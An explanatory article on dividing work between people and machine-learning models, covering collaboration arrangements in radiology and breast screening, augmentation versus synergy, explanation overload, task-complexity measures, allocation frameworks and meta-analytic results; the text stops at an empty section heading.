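# Which tasks suit joint work by people and machine-learning systems, and how much explanation is too much

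## Ways of combining people and models, and what counts as success

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its rules from examples. Models include classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and language models, which write text. An organisation can assign a task to a model, a person, or both together, and research on human–AI collaboration compares these choices. Much of the evidence comes from radiology, the reading of medical images, partly because models there now match or beat many specialists, and partly because the specialists often have information about the patient that isn't in the images.

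Suppose a radiologist finds a cloudy patch on one lung in a chest X-ray. It could be fluid, pus or blood. A classifier, using only the image, gives a probability that the lung is abnormal. The radiologist also has the patient's notes. A persistent cough in the notes would suggest pneumonia, while its absence would make cancer more likely. The radiologist has to decide whether to recommend follow-up and is responsible for that decision.

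*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed past cases from a hospital. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists saw probabilities from a classifier called CheXpert and whether they saw the clinical history. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored every answer against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that measure, CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the history improved the radiologists' accuracy, but seeing CheXpert's probabilities did not, on average, even though the radiologists shifted their own estimates towards those probabilities.

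In this example, CheXpert is the model and the radiologist is the decision maker, the person who must act on the model's output and is responsible for the result. Choosing whether to recommend follow-up is a decision task because the options are fixed. Writing the report for the treating doctor is a creation task because the content is open-ended. Since the model is sometimes wrong, the decision maker can err through overreliance, which is following the model when it is wrong, or underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

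### Five arrangements

Most organisations start with a person working alone, and this can still be useful once a model is available. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did worse with the model's probability than without it when that probability was in the middle of its range.

A model can also work alone, so that its output takes effect without anyone looking at the case. This is still unusual in medicine. Of the 119 radiology products on the market in 2020, most supported a radiologist rather than working alone. One exception is IDx-DR, which tests for retinal damage from diabetes. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening software, describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous system in diagnostic imaging.

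Far more often, the model advises and the person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the model's input. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed such a system in ordinary hospital use, across 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The model checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis. When the model detects a clot, the scan moves to the top of the radiologist's queue with an orange alert, a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region.

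In the first year after the system arrived, radiologists rejected 30% of the model's positive findings; by the second year they rejected 12%. The drop could mean that underreliance ended because radiologists learned to stop rejecting correct findings, or that overreliance grew because they stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both explanations open because an agreement rate cannot distinguish between them. To find out which is right, a hospital would have to check whether the model was correct in each case.

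Deferral is a rule by which the model hands a case to a person, and breast screening now has a commercial example. European screening programmes commonly have two readers look at each mammogram, although about 97% are normal. According to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026), Vara announced European certification in September 2026 for a system that reports some of the normal ones without a radiologist. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* explains that the model alone can report exams it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads every other exam. Vara's monitoring software also tracks each site's cancer detection, recall rates and changes of equipment, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when these leave their permitted range.

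A person and a model can also take different sub-tasks. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) describes a trial in which a large model drafted the chest X-ray report, a junior radiologist corrected the draft, and a senior radiologist reviewed and signed it. For comparison, a second junior radiologist wrote a report for each patient without the draft. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that fixed in advance which sub-tasks would go to the person and which to the model.

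Working systems often mix these arrangements. The embolism tool advises on the diagnosis, but it reorders the queue by itself.

### Augmentation and synergy

Whether any of this succeeds depends on the comparison. Write *H* for the performance of the person alone, *M* for the model alone and *T* for the two together, all on the same cases and by the same measure, with higher numbers better. Vaccaro and colleagues separate two standards:

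- Augmentation: *T* > *H*. The pair does better than the person alone.
- Synergy: *T* > max(*H*, *M*). The pair does better than whichever of the two is better alone.

A pair achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy, also called complementarity, if it does better than either the person or the model alone. The two standards are the same when the person is better than the model. When the model is better, synergy is harder to achieve, and a pair can achieve augmentation without it. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the model 73% and the two together 69%. The pair did 14 percentage points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the model alone. In the same experiment's bird-identification task, people were right 81% of the time, the model 73% and the pair 90%,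 which is synergy of 9 points.

The hotel reviews are closer to the usual result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found in *AutoAnalysis* that pairs of a person and a model scored on average 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the experiments that also measured the model alone, pairs scored on average 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone.

Synergy is possible because people and models tend to make mistakes on different cases. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace this to differences in information and capability. A radiologist can read the medical record or talk to the patient, while an X-ray model has only the image. Even with the same information, a model may pick up small variations that a person misses, and a person can reason from general knowledge of how bodies work, often after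 seeing very few examples.

The standard an organisation should use depends on who is allowed to make the decision. If either the person or the model could decide alone, the standard should be synergy, because a pair that falls short of it is a worse choice than its better member. If law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, the model can't be used alone, and the standard should be augmentation. *M* is still worth measuring in that case, because whoever imposes such a rule should know how much accuracy it gives up. In the hotel-review experiment, requiring a person to decide would have lowered accuracy by 4 points.

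A requirement for human oversight is not always a requirement for a human decision, though. Vara describes the European Union's AI Act as requiring a human to stay "on the loop" for high-risk uses, and would meet that requirement by continuously monitoring each site, with no radiologist reading the clearly normal exams. Where that is acceptable, those exams are judged by the synergy standard instead of the augmentation standard, that is, by whether a radiologist's reading adds anything to the model's. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the system at once, and augmentation remains the test where guidelines still call for a radiologist on every exam.

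Accuracy is only one measure of success. CheXpert's probabilities slowed radiologists by about 4% without improving their accuracy on average. At the hospitals with the embolism tool, scan volume rose by 16%, while the time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours and patient mortality was roughly unchanged. A hospital manager might reasonably call that a success, even without evidence of synergy. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave the tool's causal effect to later work.

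### Kinds of explanation

Where a person acts on the model's output, the organisation has to choose what else to show them. An explanation, in the broad sense, is anything beyond the output that indicates why the model gave it or how far to trust it. Six kinds of explanation are common.

| Kind | What the decision maker sees | Invented example for a chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | How likely the output is to be right | "Opacity: 72%" |
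| Feature attribution | The parts of the input that contributed most to the output | A heat map over the lower left lung |
| Similar examples | Other cases with a similar outcome | Three earlier X-rays with opacities, each with its final diagnosis |
| Counterfactual | A small change to the input that would change the output | "With this region clear, the output would be 'normal'" |
| Rule | Conditions under which the output stays the same | "With this region as dense as it is, the output is 'opacity' whatever the heart looks like" |
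| Written reasoning | Text that leads from findings to a conclusion | A paragraph that lists the findings, weighs fluid against infection and settles on infection |

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts several of these by the question a user might ask a model: feature attribution for "why?", similar examples for "what else?", and counterfactuals for "how to?", meaning how to get a different output. Haag groups anchors, the kind of rule shown in the table, with counterfactuals as their logical opposite, because an anchor identifies changes that leave the output the same, while a counterfactual identifies a change that alters it.

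A confidence score differs from the other kinds of explanation because it indicates how far to trust the output, but not why. The embolism tool's heat map shows the radiologist where to look, which makes a false alarm easier to catch, but it doesn't give the probability that the dark area is a clot. Hemmer and colleagues warn that an explanation can itself be incorrect or can lead people to weigh the available information badly, and this applies to every kind.

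The kinds also differ in length, from a single number to a page of prose. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports a small reader study in which a radiologist first dictated a report unaided, then saw the model's list of abnormalities for the same X-ray, and finally saw its full reasoning text with a structured report to copy and edit. The study had only two radiologists and ten cases, and the order was always the same. Because the radiologists had already read each X-ray twice before they saw the longer text, the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of that text from the effect of rereading. It does isolate the practical choice of how much to show about the same case.

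### Working memory and overload

More text is harder to take in because working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, is limited. In a 2001 review of the evidence, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put its capacity at about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that the person's knowledge binds into one, so several shadows on an X-ray may be several chunks to a student but one chunk to a radiologist who recognizes the pattern.

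Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation make on working memory. John Sweller, the educational psychologist who founded cognitive load theory in the 1980s, and his collaborators later distinguished three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the number of elements the task requires a person to consider at once. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, as when a radiologist has to match a paragraph in one window to a region of an image in another. Germane load is the worthwhile effort that goes into understanding and learning.

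An explanation can therefore reduce mental work or add to it. Haag draws on a related idea, cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. A heat map helps a radiologist see where an abnormality lies, but using it to estimate how likely the abnormality is takes more mental work than reading a number.

Overload is the point past which further explanation makes decisions worse, or takes more time than the reduction in errors justifies. Readers' feelings are a poor guide to overload, because a radiologist may find an explanation tiring and still make a better decision for having read it. Cowan's figure does not give a safe number of items to display either, because the size of a chunk depends on the reader, and a screen holds information that the reader need not keep in mind.

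### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

People were asking which tasks to give to machines long before machine learning. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that contained eleven statements about what people and machines each did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

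The list, read literally, recommends automating whatever machines do better, though its authors cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. CheXpert, for example, learned to recognise disease from 224,316 chest images, and so competes with radiologists at perceiving patterns and at induction, which the list had assigned to people. Later critics attacked the method as well as the entries. Some argued that comparing separate abilities misses how people and machines complement each other, and others that automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses instead of simply replacing old ones. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple theory that captures the main regularity in automation, but grant that it leaves out motivation, learning, cost and tasks that people and machines do equally well.

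Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, compared people and formulas on specific predictions rather than on general abilities. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which trained judges and a statistical formula made the same kind of prediction, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. In nearly all of them the formula did as well as the judges or better. Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula may predict very well whether a man goes to the cinema each week, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The clinical history in the radiology experiment is similar, because it is useful to the radiologist but unavailable to the model. Agarwal and colleagues' evidence suggests that the difficulty lies in combining this information with the model's prediction. Their radiologists gave the prediction too little weight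 and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same image.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. Because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, they judge a design first by its effects on the person, including mental workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of error. Under their scheme, the embolism tool automates much of the analysis and leaves the choice of diagnosis to the radiologist. Vara's system automates the work through to the report when a mammogram is clearly normal.

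## Describing a task: type, complexity, checkability and stakes

Levels of automation describe how much of a task a machine does. To decide how much it should do, an organisation first has to describe the task, and the name of a job is usually too broad. When a museum digitises its insect collection, for example, staff photograph each specimen, copy its label into a database and check the copies. A model might suit one of these steps and not another, so each needs its own description. Nine attributes of a task affect this decision.

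| Attribute | Test question |
|---|---|
| Type | Does the person choose among fixed options (a decision task) or produce open-ended content (a creation task)? |
| Complexity | How many facts and steps does the task have, how do they depend on one another, and do they change during the work? |
| Uncertainty of the outcome | Could someone with all the available facts still be wrong? |
| Checkability | How long does a competent person need to tell whether a given output is right? |
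| Divisibility | Could one party finish a part and hand it over without explaining everything behind it? |
| Feedback | When does the decision maker learn whether the output was right, and in what share of cases? |
| Volume and time pressure | How many cases arrive, and how long can each one wait? |
| Cost of error | What does each kind of mistake cost, and can anyone undo it? |
| Accountability | Who has to answer for the result, and could that person have prevented the mistake? |

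Some of these details are quick to fill in. A finance clerk, for example, knows how many invoices arrive each month and who signs off the accounts. The type of task is usually just as easy to identify, and is worth recording because experiments have found different average results for decision and creation tasks. Checkability, feedback and complexity need more thought.

Checkability depends on what the decision maker can find out at the time. A task may have a right answer that they can't check. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who use language models for health information, points out that much of the research on reliance uses tasks with a verifiable answer. But often only the experimenter can verify it. For example, a participant predicting whether a defendant will reoffend can't look up what happened, while the researcher has the outcome on file.

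Checking also has to be quick compared with doing the task. Suppose a task takes *d* minutes from scratch and checking the model's output takes *c* minutes. The check finds an error in a share *e* of cases, and the person then starts again. The average time with the model is *c* + *e* × *d*, so the model saves time only if *c* is less than (1 − *e*) × *d*. If an invoice takes 60 seconds to code and 10 to check, and the model is wrong on one in twenty, the average falls to 13 seconds. If a legal argument takes four hours to write and three and a half to check, and one draft in five is unusable, the average rises to 4 hours 18 minutes. Both calculations assume that the check catches every error, so they leave out the consequences of any it misses.

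People need feedback to learn from experience how far to rely on a model. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) describes a hard case, predicting how Alzheimer's disease will progress. The predictions are for months or years ahead, so clinicians get no immediate result they can use to adjust their trust in the model. Even the later result may be unclear, since experts still debate categories such as mild cognitive impairment. Feedback can also be one-sided. A bank learns whether the borrowers it approved repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have done so.

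### Complexity is not difficulty

Complexity has a standard definition. Robert Wood, in *Task complexity* (1986), describes every task in terms of its product, the acts required to make the product, and the information cues that a person uses along the way. From these Wood derives three dimensions of complexity:

- Component complexity is the number of distinct acts and cues. A loan officer who weighs twenty facts about each applicant has a more complex task than one who weighs five.
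- Coordinative complexity is how far the acts and cues depend on one another, including the order in which they must come. A hospital scheduler who moves one operation changes which theatres, staff and beds are free for the others.
- Dynamic complexity is how much the acts, the cues or the links between them change during the task. An ambulance dispatcher has to revise the plan whenever a new call comes in.

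Dynamic complexity is easy to confuse with uncertainty. *Living in the Age of AI* (Salimzadeh, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, separates them by what the person knows when choosing. In a dynamic task the facts change but are available at each point, while in an uncertain task some of them are missing. For example, an ambulance dispatcher knows where every ambulance is now, but someone deciding where to station ambulances tomorrow night doesn't know where the accidents will be.

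Difficulty depends on who does the task. Reading a chest X-ray is equally complex for a student and a radiologist, but much harder for the student. Adding up a column of 500 numbers has high component complexity but is trivial for a computer. Difficulty is therefore more useful for dividing cases between a person and a model than for describing the task itself.

Counting cues still requires judgement about which ones to count. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, count only the cues that a person must process in parallel. A safety checklist with forty independent items is simple by that rule, because the inspector deals with one item at a time, but complex by Wood's component measure. An organisation that wants to know where people will make mistakes should probably record both figures, since a long list makes omissions likely and parallel cues strain working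 memory.

### How experiments have handled complexity

Anyone using published experiments as a guide needs to know whether their tasks resemble the task at hand. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) surveyed 127 papers on human–AI decision making, published between January 2019 and August 2022, and scored each paper's task on Wood's three dimensions. Wood's theory combines the dimensions into a weighted total, but nobody has established the weights, so the survey keeps the three scores separate.

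In one example of this scoring, a participant sees seven facts about a defendant, including age, prior convictions and the charge, and makes an initial decision about whether the defendant will reoffend within two years. The participant then sees the model's prediction and makes a final decision. The seven facts and the prediction give a component complexity of 8. The initial decision, the review of the prediction and the final decision give a coordinative complexity of 3. Nothing changes during the task, so dynamic complexity is 0.

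Explanations also count as cues, because the participant has to take them in along with the prediction. Highlighting the important features adds one cue, and a counterfactual adds two, a feature and a new value for it. Interactive explanations can add far more. If a participant can change any of *n* features and see how the prediction changes, the survey counts every combination of features as a possible cue, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 in all. The *n* features were already there, so the increase is 2ⁿ − 1 − *n*, or 120 for seven features. Nobody would examine all 120 combinations, so the figure is an upper limit on what the display offers and a poor estimate of the load on an actual participant.

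By this scoring, 33.7% of the tasks had fewer than five cues, 40% had five to nine and 26.2% had more than nine. The average was 6.9, excluding outliers, which reached 132 cues. Few tasks were dynamic, with 95% scoring between 0 and 2 on that measure. More than 93% of the low-complexity tasks had low stakes and needed no special knowledge, while the highly complex tasks were more often realistic, risky and dependent on expertise. Of the studies, 67.7% did not report how high the stakes were. A manager in a hospital or a bank will therefore find many experiments on simple, low-stakes tasks and fewer on work like their own.

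The scores have weaknesses. Each case that a participant judges counts as a step, so an experiment in which people inspected 210 drinking glasses got a coordinative score of 420. That number reflects the length of the session, but Wood's term refers to dependence between parts. The boundaries at five and nine cues come from the psychologist George Miller's estimate of how many items people hold in short-term memory. Cowan's later figure of about four chunks would put them lower. The size of a chunk depends on the person, so using either figure brings difficulty back into a measure that should exclude it. Salimzadeh and colleagues note that their rules give a plain table and an elaborate plot the same score and leave out stakes.

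They found only three papers in which researchers had considered complexity when designing the task, and the results conflicted. People inspecting objects for defects with a model's help did worse when the objects had more features, and people estimating apartment prices found the model's errors harder to spot when they saw more features. But people looking for a house to rent did about as well with five requirements as with three, apparently because they learned as they went.

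### The trip-planning experiments

The Delft group then varied complexity and uncertainty themselves. In *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024), 258 people recruited online tried to choose the route that best saved time and money. Each group had to consider 4, 8 or 12 constraints, such as fares, traffic and weather. Half the groups had a diagnostic task, in which the facts needed for the answer were already available. Their trips were to start immediately, and the interface gave exact values. The other half had a prognostic task, which requires a prediction. Their trips were two weeks away, and the interface gave ranges and probabilities. Everyone planned three trips, choosing first without the model and then again after seeing its suggestion. In every group, the model was right on two of the three trips.

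Salimzadeh gives these averages:

| Measure | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final choices that were right | 79% | 58% | 61% |
| Score for switching from a wrong choice to right advice (0 to 1) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Score for keeping a right choice against wrong advice (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

With more constraints, people took more of the model's good advice, so underreliance fell, but they also gave up more of their own right answers, so overreliance rose. They scored above the model's own 67% with 4 constraints, but below it with 8 or 12, which rules out synergy in those two cases. Because no group worked without the model throughout, the final scores alone don't show how much the model helped.

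Uncertainty had a similar effect. Final choices were right 72% of the time on diagnostic trips and 60% on prognostic ones. The exception was the hardest combination, prognostic trips with 12 constraints, where accuracy rose from its low point at 8 constraints to near the model's. Salimzadeh reads this as a turning point at which people begin to rely on the model more appropriately. But participants may just have been copying the model, since copying every suggestion would score exactly 67%. They also tended to make their final choice within about twenty seconds of seeing the advice, without rechecking the routes, which fits copying better than careful judgement.

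Complexity and uncertainty changed how people used the model without changing how much they said they trusted it. An organisation that surveys its staff about trust could therefore miss a large shift in reliance.

Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, repeated the exercise with 256 people working in pairs, using trips with either 4 or 8 constraints. Each person chose a route alone, the two discussed their choices in a chat, the model made its suggestion, and the pair agreed on an answer. Complexity and uncertainty each still lowered accuracy when people worked in pairs. The gain from the individual choices to the joint answer was larger on complex trips, but it could have come from either the discussion or the model's advice, since every pair had both. Complex trips also scored higher on efficiency, defined as accuracy divided by time. Since accuracy fell, the pairs must have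 spent less time on these trips.

Both experiments fixed the model's accuracy at 67% at every level of complexity. This isolates how complexity affects people, but real models often get worse on harder cases too. The participants planned invented trips for small bonuses and had no training beyond a short tutorial. The direction of the results probably carries over to professional work better than the percentages do.

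### Three ways to turn a description into a choice

Researchers have proposed several schemes that use attributes like these to choose how a person and a model should work together. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, started from people's preferences. They listed 100 tasks, from cleaning a house to diagnosing cancer, and asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate them on four factors: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Respondents also chose how much to delegate, from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI alone). The analysis used 992 responses, about ten for each task.

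Respondents most often wanted a person to lead and a machine to assist, and no task's average rating was close enough to 4 to count as a preference for full automation. Trust in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with delegation, at 0.59 when respondents imagined handing the task to an expert and 0.52 when they imagined doing it themselves. They were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. People wanted explanations more for risky tasks, but neither risk nor the wish for an explanation correlated significantly with delegation once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

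These are opinions, and respondents often disagreed about the same task. Their agreement was 0.06 for tasks they would do themselves and 0.17 for tasks they would give to an expert, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Opinions also become outdated. In 2019 respondents gave cancer diagnosis a delegation score of 2, which means the person leads, and rated the machine's ability 2.4 out of 5. Since September 2026 Vara's breast-screening system has had European certification to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Preferences still matter, because staff may resist an arrangement they dislike and some tasks are worth doing for their own sake. Respondents were more willing to delegate scheduling an important business meeting than reading a bedtime story to their child, although they rated the meeting as riskier.

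Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, classify tasks mainly by risk and complexity. They grade both as low, intermediate or high and match the nine combinations to three roles for the model. The model works autonomously on simple, low-risk tasks, such as approving routine requests for time off, and assists with tasks in between, such as inspecting infrastructure. On complex, high-risk tasks such as medical diagnosis, it takes an adversarial role, looking for flaws in the conclusion of the person leading the work. Stakeholders' preferences can override these assignments, as when patients want a human to give them bad news.

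The grid is easy to use, but it is based on other people's studies, and Afroogh and colleagues call for tests in particular fields. They say that leaving AI out entirely is never justified, yet they endorse a finding that doctors should sometimes avoid it for intermediate-risk patients, whose cases are the most uncertain. If that finding holds, risk and complexity aren't enough to choose AI's role, and the grid should include uncertainty as a separate factor.

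In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use a longer list of 18 criteria, covering the task, the effects on workers and the reasons for considering AI. Low scores favour automation, middling scores favour a model that advises a person, and high scores favour a back-and-forth in which each builds on the other's work. The criteria are weighted differently, with high stakes counting three times as much as component complexity.

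The researchers, at Australia's national science agency, tried the rubric on three kinds of scientific work, using interviews with 24 experts. They divided each into three steps:

- In protein crystallization, scientists look for conditions that make a protein form crystals, so that X-rays can reveal its structure. Judging whether a crystal had formed scored 24 and choosing the first set of conditions scored 30, both of which suggest advice. Choosing the follow-up conditions scored 35, which suggests back-and-forth work, because nobody can predict how the conditions will interact.
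- In genome annotation, scientists identify genes and work out what they do. Both of these steps scored 35, and checking the quality of the finished data scored 30.
- In collections digitisation, photographing specimens scored 16, the lowest of all nine steps and the only one to suggest automation. Transcribing the labels scored 25 and checking the transcriptions scored 29.

Two researchers scored each step and gave opposite answers on about 20% of the entries before discussing them. The cut-offs between the three modes came from clusters in the same nine scores, so the trial could hardly have shown them to be wrong. Adding up points also lets one attribute offset another. The researchers rated photographing specimens as high-stakes, but its total still made it the best candidate for automation. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria, such as an ethical reason to keep a person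 involved, should determine the mode regardless of the total.

| Framework | What its authors tried it on | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Lubars and Tan: motivation, difficulty, risk, trust | 992 survey responses about 100 tasks | Preference, and only in part |
| Afroogh and colleagues: risk and complexity | Examples from earlier studies | Nothing demonstrated yet |
| Irons and colleagues: 18 weighted criteria | Nine steps of scientific work, scored from interviews | Nothing demonstrated yet |

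None of the three trials compared how people and models performed under the recommended arrangement with how they performed under another. The three schemes are therefore best used as checklists, to help an organisation find questions it has forgotten to ask. They can't replace measuring how well the person, the model and the two together perform. None of the schemes has a separate entry for how easily a person can check an output.

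### Three tasks scored

The ratings below apply the nine attributes to three familiar pieces of work. Invoice coding means assigning each supplier's bill to an account in the company's books. Tumour grading means judging from a tissue sample how aggressive a cancer looks. For breast cancer, a pathologist scores how far the cells still form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei are and how many are dividing, then adds the three scores. A legal brief is a written argument to a court. The ratings are illustrative, and a real firm or hospital would replace them with its own.

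| Attribute | Invoice coding | Tumour grading | Legal brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Decision | Decision | Creation |
| Component complexity | Low: supplier, item, amount, purchase order | Medium: three features, each judged over many cells | High: facts, statutes, precedents, the other side's case |
| Coordinative complexity | Low: most invoices are independent | Low: three scores make one total | High: a change to one argument affects the rest |
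| Dynamic complexity | Low | Low: the sample stays the same | Medium: new filings and rulings may arrive |
| Uncertainty of the outcome | Low: written rules settle most cases | Medium: experts disagree on borderline samples | High: a judge decides |
| Checkability | High: seconds, against the purchase order | Low: needs a second expert reading | Mixed: minutes for a citation, hours for the argument |
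| Divisibility | Low: already one short step | Medium: counting dividing cells is separable | High: research, drafting, citation checks |
| Feedback | Weeks, when someone reconciles the accounts | Years, and only indirectly | Months, in a single ruling |
| Volume and time pressure | Thousands a month, days to spare | Dozens a week, days to spare | A few a month, fixed deadlines |
| Cost of error | Low, usually reversible | High: too much or too little treatment | High: a lost case or a penalty from the court |
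| Accountability | Finance manager | Pathologist who signs the report | Lawyer who signs the brief |

Invoice coding looks like a good candidate for a model working alone, with a person checking a sample, because the volume is high, the results are easy to check and errors can be reversed. The case weakens if any of these changes. A bill for a new factory is as complex to code as a bill for printer paper, but an error would be much more serious, so it should have its own row.

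Tumour grading is hard to check and provides little feedback. A pathologist who doubts the model's grade can only read the sample again or ask a colleague, and may never learn who was right. Grading is at least a diagnostic task, since everything it depends on is already on the slide. Predicting whether the cancer will return is prognostic, and an organisation should score it separately even if the same software does both. Under Afroogh and colleagues' grid, the pathologist would grade first and then use the model to challenge the result. Alternatively, the organisation could limit the model to counting dividing cells and marking each one, so that the pathologist can check the count by eye.

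A legal brief can be classified in two ways, depending on how the task is described. Afroogh and colleagues class document creation as complex but low-risk, and sensitive legal research as high-risk but only moderately complex, and a brief involves both. They recommend an assisting model in either case, but that leaves open which parts the model should do. Rating each step separately makes this clearer. Searching for relevant precedents suits a model if a lawyer then reads the cases it finds, because confirming that a case exists and supports the point takes minutes. Choosing which argument to lead with requires knowledge of the client and the judge, and nobody can check that choice before the ruling.

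## What experiments show about which tasks gain

None of these frameworks predicts how well a person and a model will do together, but hundreds of experiments have measured it. They use different scales. For example, one reports the percentage of images people sorted correctly, and another a mark out of seven for a written summary. To average such results, researchers convert each one to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for experiments with few participants. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

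### The 2024 review

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126. They kept the 74 that reported how well the person did alone, the model alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, or values of *g*, because many experiments tested several versions of a system. Most of the models were older kinds that classify or predict, and few were generative models, which produce text, images or code.

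| Results included | Effect sizes | Augmentation (*g*) | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval for synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Model better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

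On average, people working with a model did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or model, working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.64 means the average pair did better than about 74% of people working alone.

Creation tasks did better than decision tasks on synergy, and the difference was statistically significant. But only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their true average could be zero. Who was better alone made a larger difference. Pairs gained when the person was better and lost when the model was. (The two figures in the "Person better alone" row measure the same thing, and differ only because the researchers estimated each column with its own statistical model. When they analysed those 121 results separately, both came to 0.39.)

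Results varied widely around these averages, and about 98% of the spread in the synergy results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Pairs roughly matched their better member when the task used images (0.07) and fell far behind when it used numerical data (−1.08), so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any one task. The augmentation figure may be too high. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which suggests that some disappointing results went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for synergy.

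### The 2026 update on generative models

Results for classifiers may not carry over to language models, which can draft, answer questions and revise. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues therefore considered only experiments with generative models. They built AI agents that search for new papers, decide which qualify, extract the numbers and recalculate the averages on a schedule. By 26 October 2026 the agents had narrowed 15,495 records to 420 papers, with 1,955 effect sizes.

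The averages given earlier, 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy, are close to those in the 2024 review, although the two reviews share almost no experiments. The synergy figure is much less certain than the augmentation figure. It comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the model alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the eight biggest outliers among the experiments.

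In the 2024 review, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, which gave some reason to expect better results. The newer figure doesn't continue that rise, though the two sets of experiments are too different to form a single trend.

In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did better by both standards when the person and the model divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks. Two of the three such experiments in the 2024 review show that the division has to suit their abilities. In one, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave the model feedback on particular features, and the model then made the assessment. Together they were right 93% of the time, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the model alone. In the other, a model wrote summaries and people edited them, although people were better at writing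 them. Editing raised the score of the model's summaries from 4.7 to 5.5 out of 7, but summaries that people wrote unaided scored 5.8.

The evidence for dividing work is still weak. Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features of the experiments one at a time, without correcting for the number of comparisons. If dividing the work made no difference to synergy, a result as strong as theirs would turn up about 3% of the time, and a few such results are likely among many comparisons. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

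Automation adds risks, since an agent can miss a paper or misread a design, and the mistake then affects every later step. To check for such mistakes, an agent from a different family of models repeated 30 decisions at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the choices made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they don't regard this as a formal test of reliability. Variation between experiments is again very high, at about 94% for synergy. The agents also accept only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are probably under-represented.

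The two reviews disagree about explanations. *AutoAnalysis* links them to greater augmentation, while the 2024 review finds no effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that synergy may also be weak because experiments rarely tell people whether their answers were right.

### Why a better model brings more augmentation and less synergy

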